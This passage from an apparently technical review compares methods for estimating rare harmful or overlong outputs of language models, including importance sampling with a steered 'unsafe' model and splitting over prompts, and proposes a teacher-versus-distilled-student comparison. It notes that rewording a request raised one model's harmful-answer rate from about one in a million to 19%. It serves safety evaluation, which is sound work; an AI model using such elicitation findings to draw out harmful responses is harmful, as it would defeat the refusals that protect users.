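The weight is a product over all tokens, so in a long response small differences between the models can multiply into enormous ones. To limit this, Angell and colleagues can have the unsafe model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, which then doesn't change the weight. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. They choose the steering strength, the switching point and the mixture by testing combinations on a tenth of the prompts.

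They tested five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 responses per request mostly agreed with counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The comparison excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response, so it doesn't test accuracy at much lower rates. The paper also reports estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which could be badly wrong if the unsafe model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model would give.

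The choice of prompt greatly affected the estimates. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% when another model reworded the request, even though the rewording wasn't designed to defeat the refusal. A rate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence of a model's disposition over all the ways users might ask.

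These estimates can also be used for forecasting. Angell and colleagues divided 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were close, but this test is much easier than forecasting a deployment. Each original request had 25 rewordings, so for nearly every request in the second group, the first group contained another rewording of the same original. The second group was also little more than twice as large as the first.

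*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses multilevel splitting on prompts and needs only the model's text output. The method turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens. It runs 1,000 such prompts and keeps the 10% with the most severe responses. It then makes small changes to their numbers to create new prompts whose responses are at least as severe as those it kept, and repeats the process until enough responses cross the chosen threshold.

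For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold was a response of 20,000 tokens. After three rounds of keeping the top tenth, about a third of the prompts reached it, which gives an estimated probability of $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 evaluations, and the same number of direct samples would produce about one case on average. The method agreed with direct sampling in four tests on open-weight models, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities. They measured only overlong and repetitive responses, which are easy to score by degree. Splitting can't choose which prompts to keep if a behaviour has no intermediate degrees to score, which may be true of a harmful act.

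*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Angell et al., 2026) uses a random walk to sample whole responses that a judge scores highly. Its experiments measure the readability of stories from a small model.

The methods also differ in what they treat as random, so their results can't simply replace one another.

| Method | Where the rarity lies | Behaviour measured | Largest models tested |
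|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over inputs | Inputs, with greedy output | One token | Four layers |
| Activation extrapolation or splitting | Inputs, with greedy output | One token | Four layers |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Inputs and samples | A set sentence, a keyword or a whole response | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Importance sampling with an unsafe model | Samples, for a given prompt | A whole harmful response | Phi-4 |
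| Splitting over prompts | Inputs, plus samples for commercial models | Response length or repetition | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

Researchers have checked estimated probabilities against direct counts down to around 1 in a billion, but only for single tokens from tiny models. For whole responses from ordinary chat models, they have checked only down to around 1 in 10,000.

### How to compare a teacher with its student

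None of these studies compares a teacher with its distilled student, though Eshra and colleagues tested one of DeepSeek-R1's students, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It generated more than 20,000 tokens on 16% of prompts from one distribution and 35% from another, so the behaviour was not rare. The researchers didn't test DeepSeek-R1 or the model the student started from, so their result can't show whether distillation caused the problem.

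A proper comparison would measure the teacher, and the student before and after distillation. Suppose the teacher's rate is 1 in 10,000 and the distilled student's is 2 in 10,000. If the student began at 20 in 10,000, distillation removed most of the behaviour. If it began at 0.2 in 10,000, distillation made the behaviour ten times more common and raised its rate above the teacher's. To isolate the effect of truncation, the developer would also need a student trained on the same text with full-vocabulary targets. The developer should train each version several times, because students of the same teacher can differ widely.

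All the models should answer the same new prompts at the same sampling settings. Using many prompts matters more than taking many responses from each. If one prompt in 1,000 produces the behaviour 10% of the time and the others never do, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, but a set of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing no risky ones. In that case, even thousands of responses per prompt wouldn't reveal the behaviour. The figure of 235,000 responses assumes that the responses are independent, which they are not if many come from the same prompt.

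With access to both models' weights, the developer could adapt the method of Angell and colleagues and use one set of responses for both. Half would come from an unsafe version of the teacher and half from an unsafe version of the student. If $r(y\mid x)$ is the average of the two unsafe versions' probabilities, and $h(y)$ is one for a harmful response and zero otherwise, the estimates are

$$\hat D_{\text{teacher}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i)}{r(y_i\mid x_i)}\,h(y_i), \qquad \hat D_{\text{student}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{q(y_i\mid x_i)}{r(y_i\mid x_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

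Here $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole response, at the settings used in deployment. Using the same responses for both models cancels some of the random error when we compare the two estimates, especially if the models are similar. Both models must use the same tokens, as they usually do in logit distillation. Sampling from the unsafe versions of both makes us less likely to miss harmful answers that only one model tends to give.

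Importance sampling can estimate an overall rate with one response per prompt instead of 1,000, because its estimates are still right on average and the error shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If the tenfold to twentyfold saving carried over, the comparison that takes 235,000 direct samples from each model would take roughly 12,000 to 24,000. People could check the flagged responses that carry the most weight, so that a judge's false alarms don't obscure the difference between the models.

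Before relying on the estimates, the developer should check them against direct counts for a behaviour that occurs in around 1 in 1,000 responses in both models. A steering vector may work well on the teacher but badly on the student, and the student's estimate could then be too low, making the student look safer than it is. If one or two responses provide most of the total weight, the estimate is probably unreliable. A more even spread doesn't prove that the estimate is accurate, because responses that the unsafe versions never produce add nothing to the total.

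If the developer can access the teacher only through an interface, these weights are unavailable. The developer could still count occurrences directly, or use splitting over prompts if a judge can score degrees of harm. To forecast to deployment scale, the developer would need to fit a separate line to each model's highest elicitation probabilities and check it on a larger set of prompts not used in the fit.
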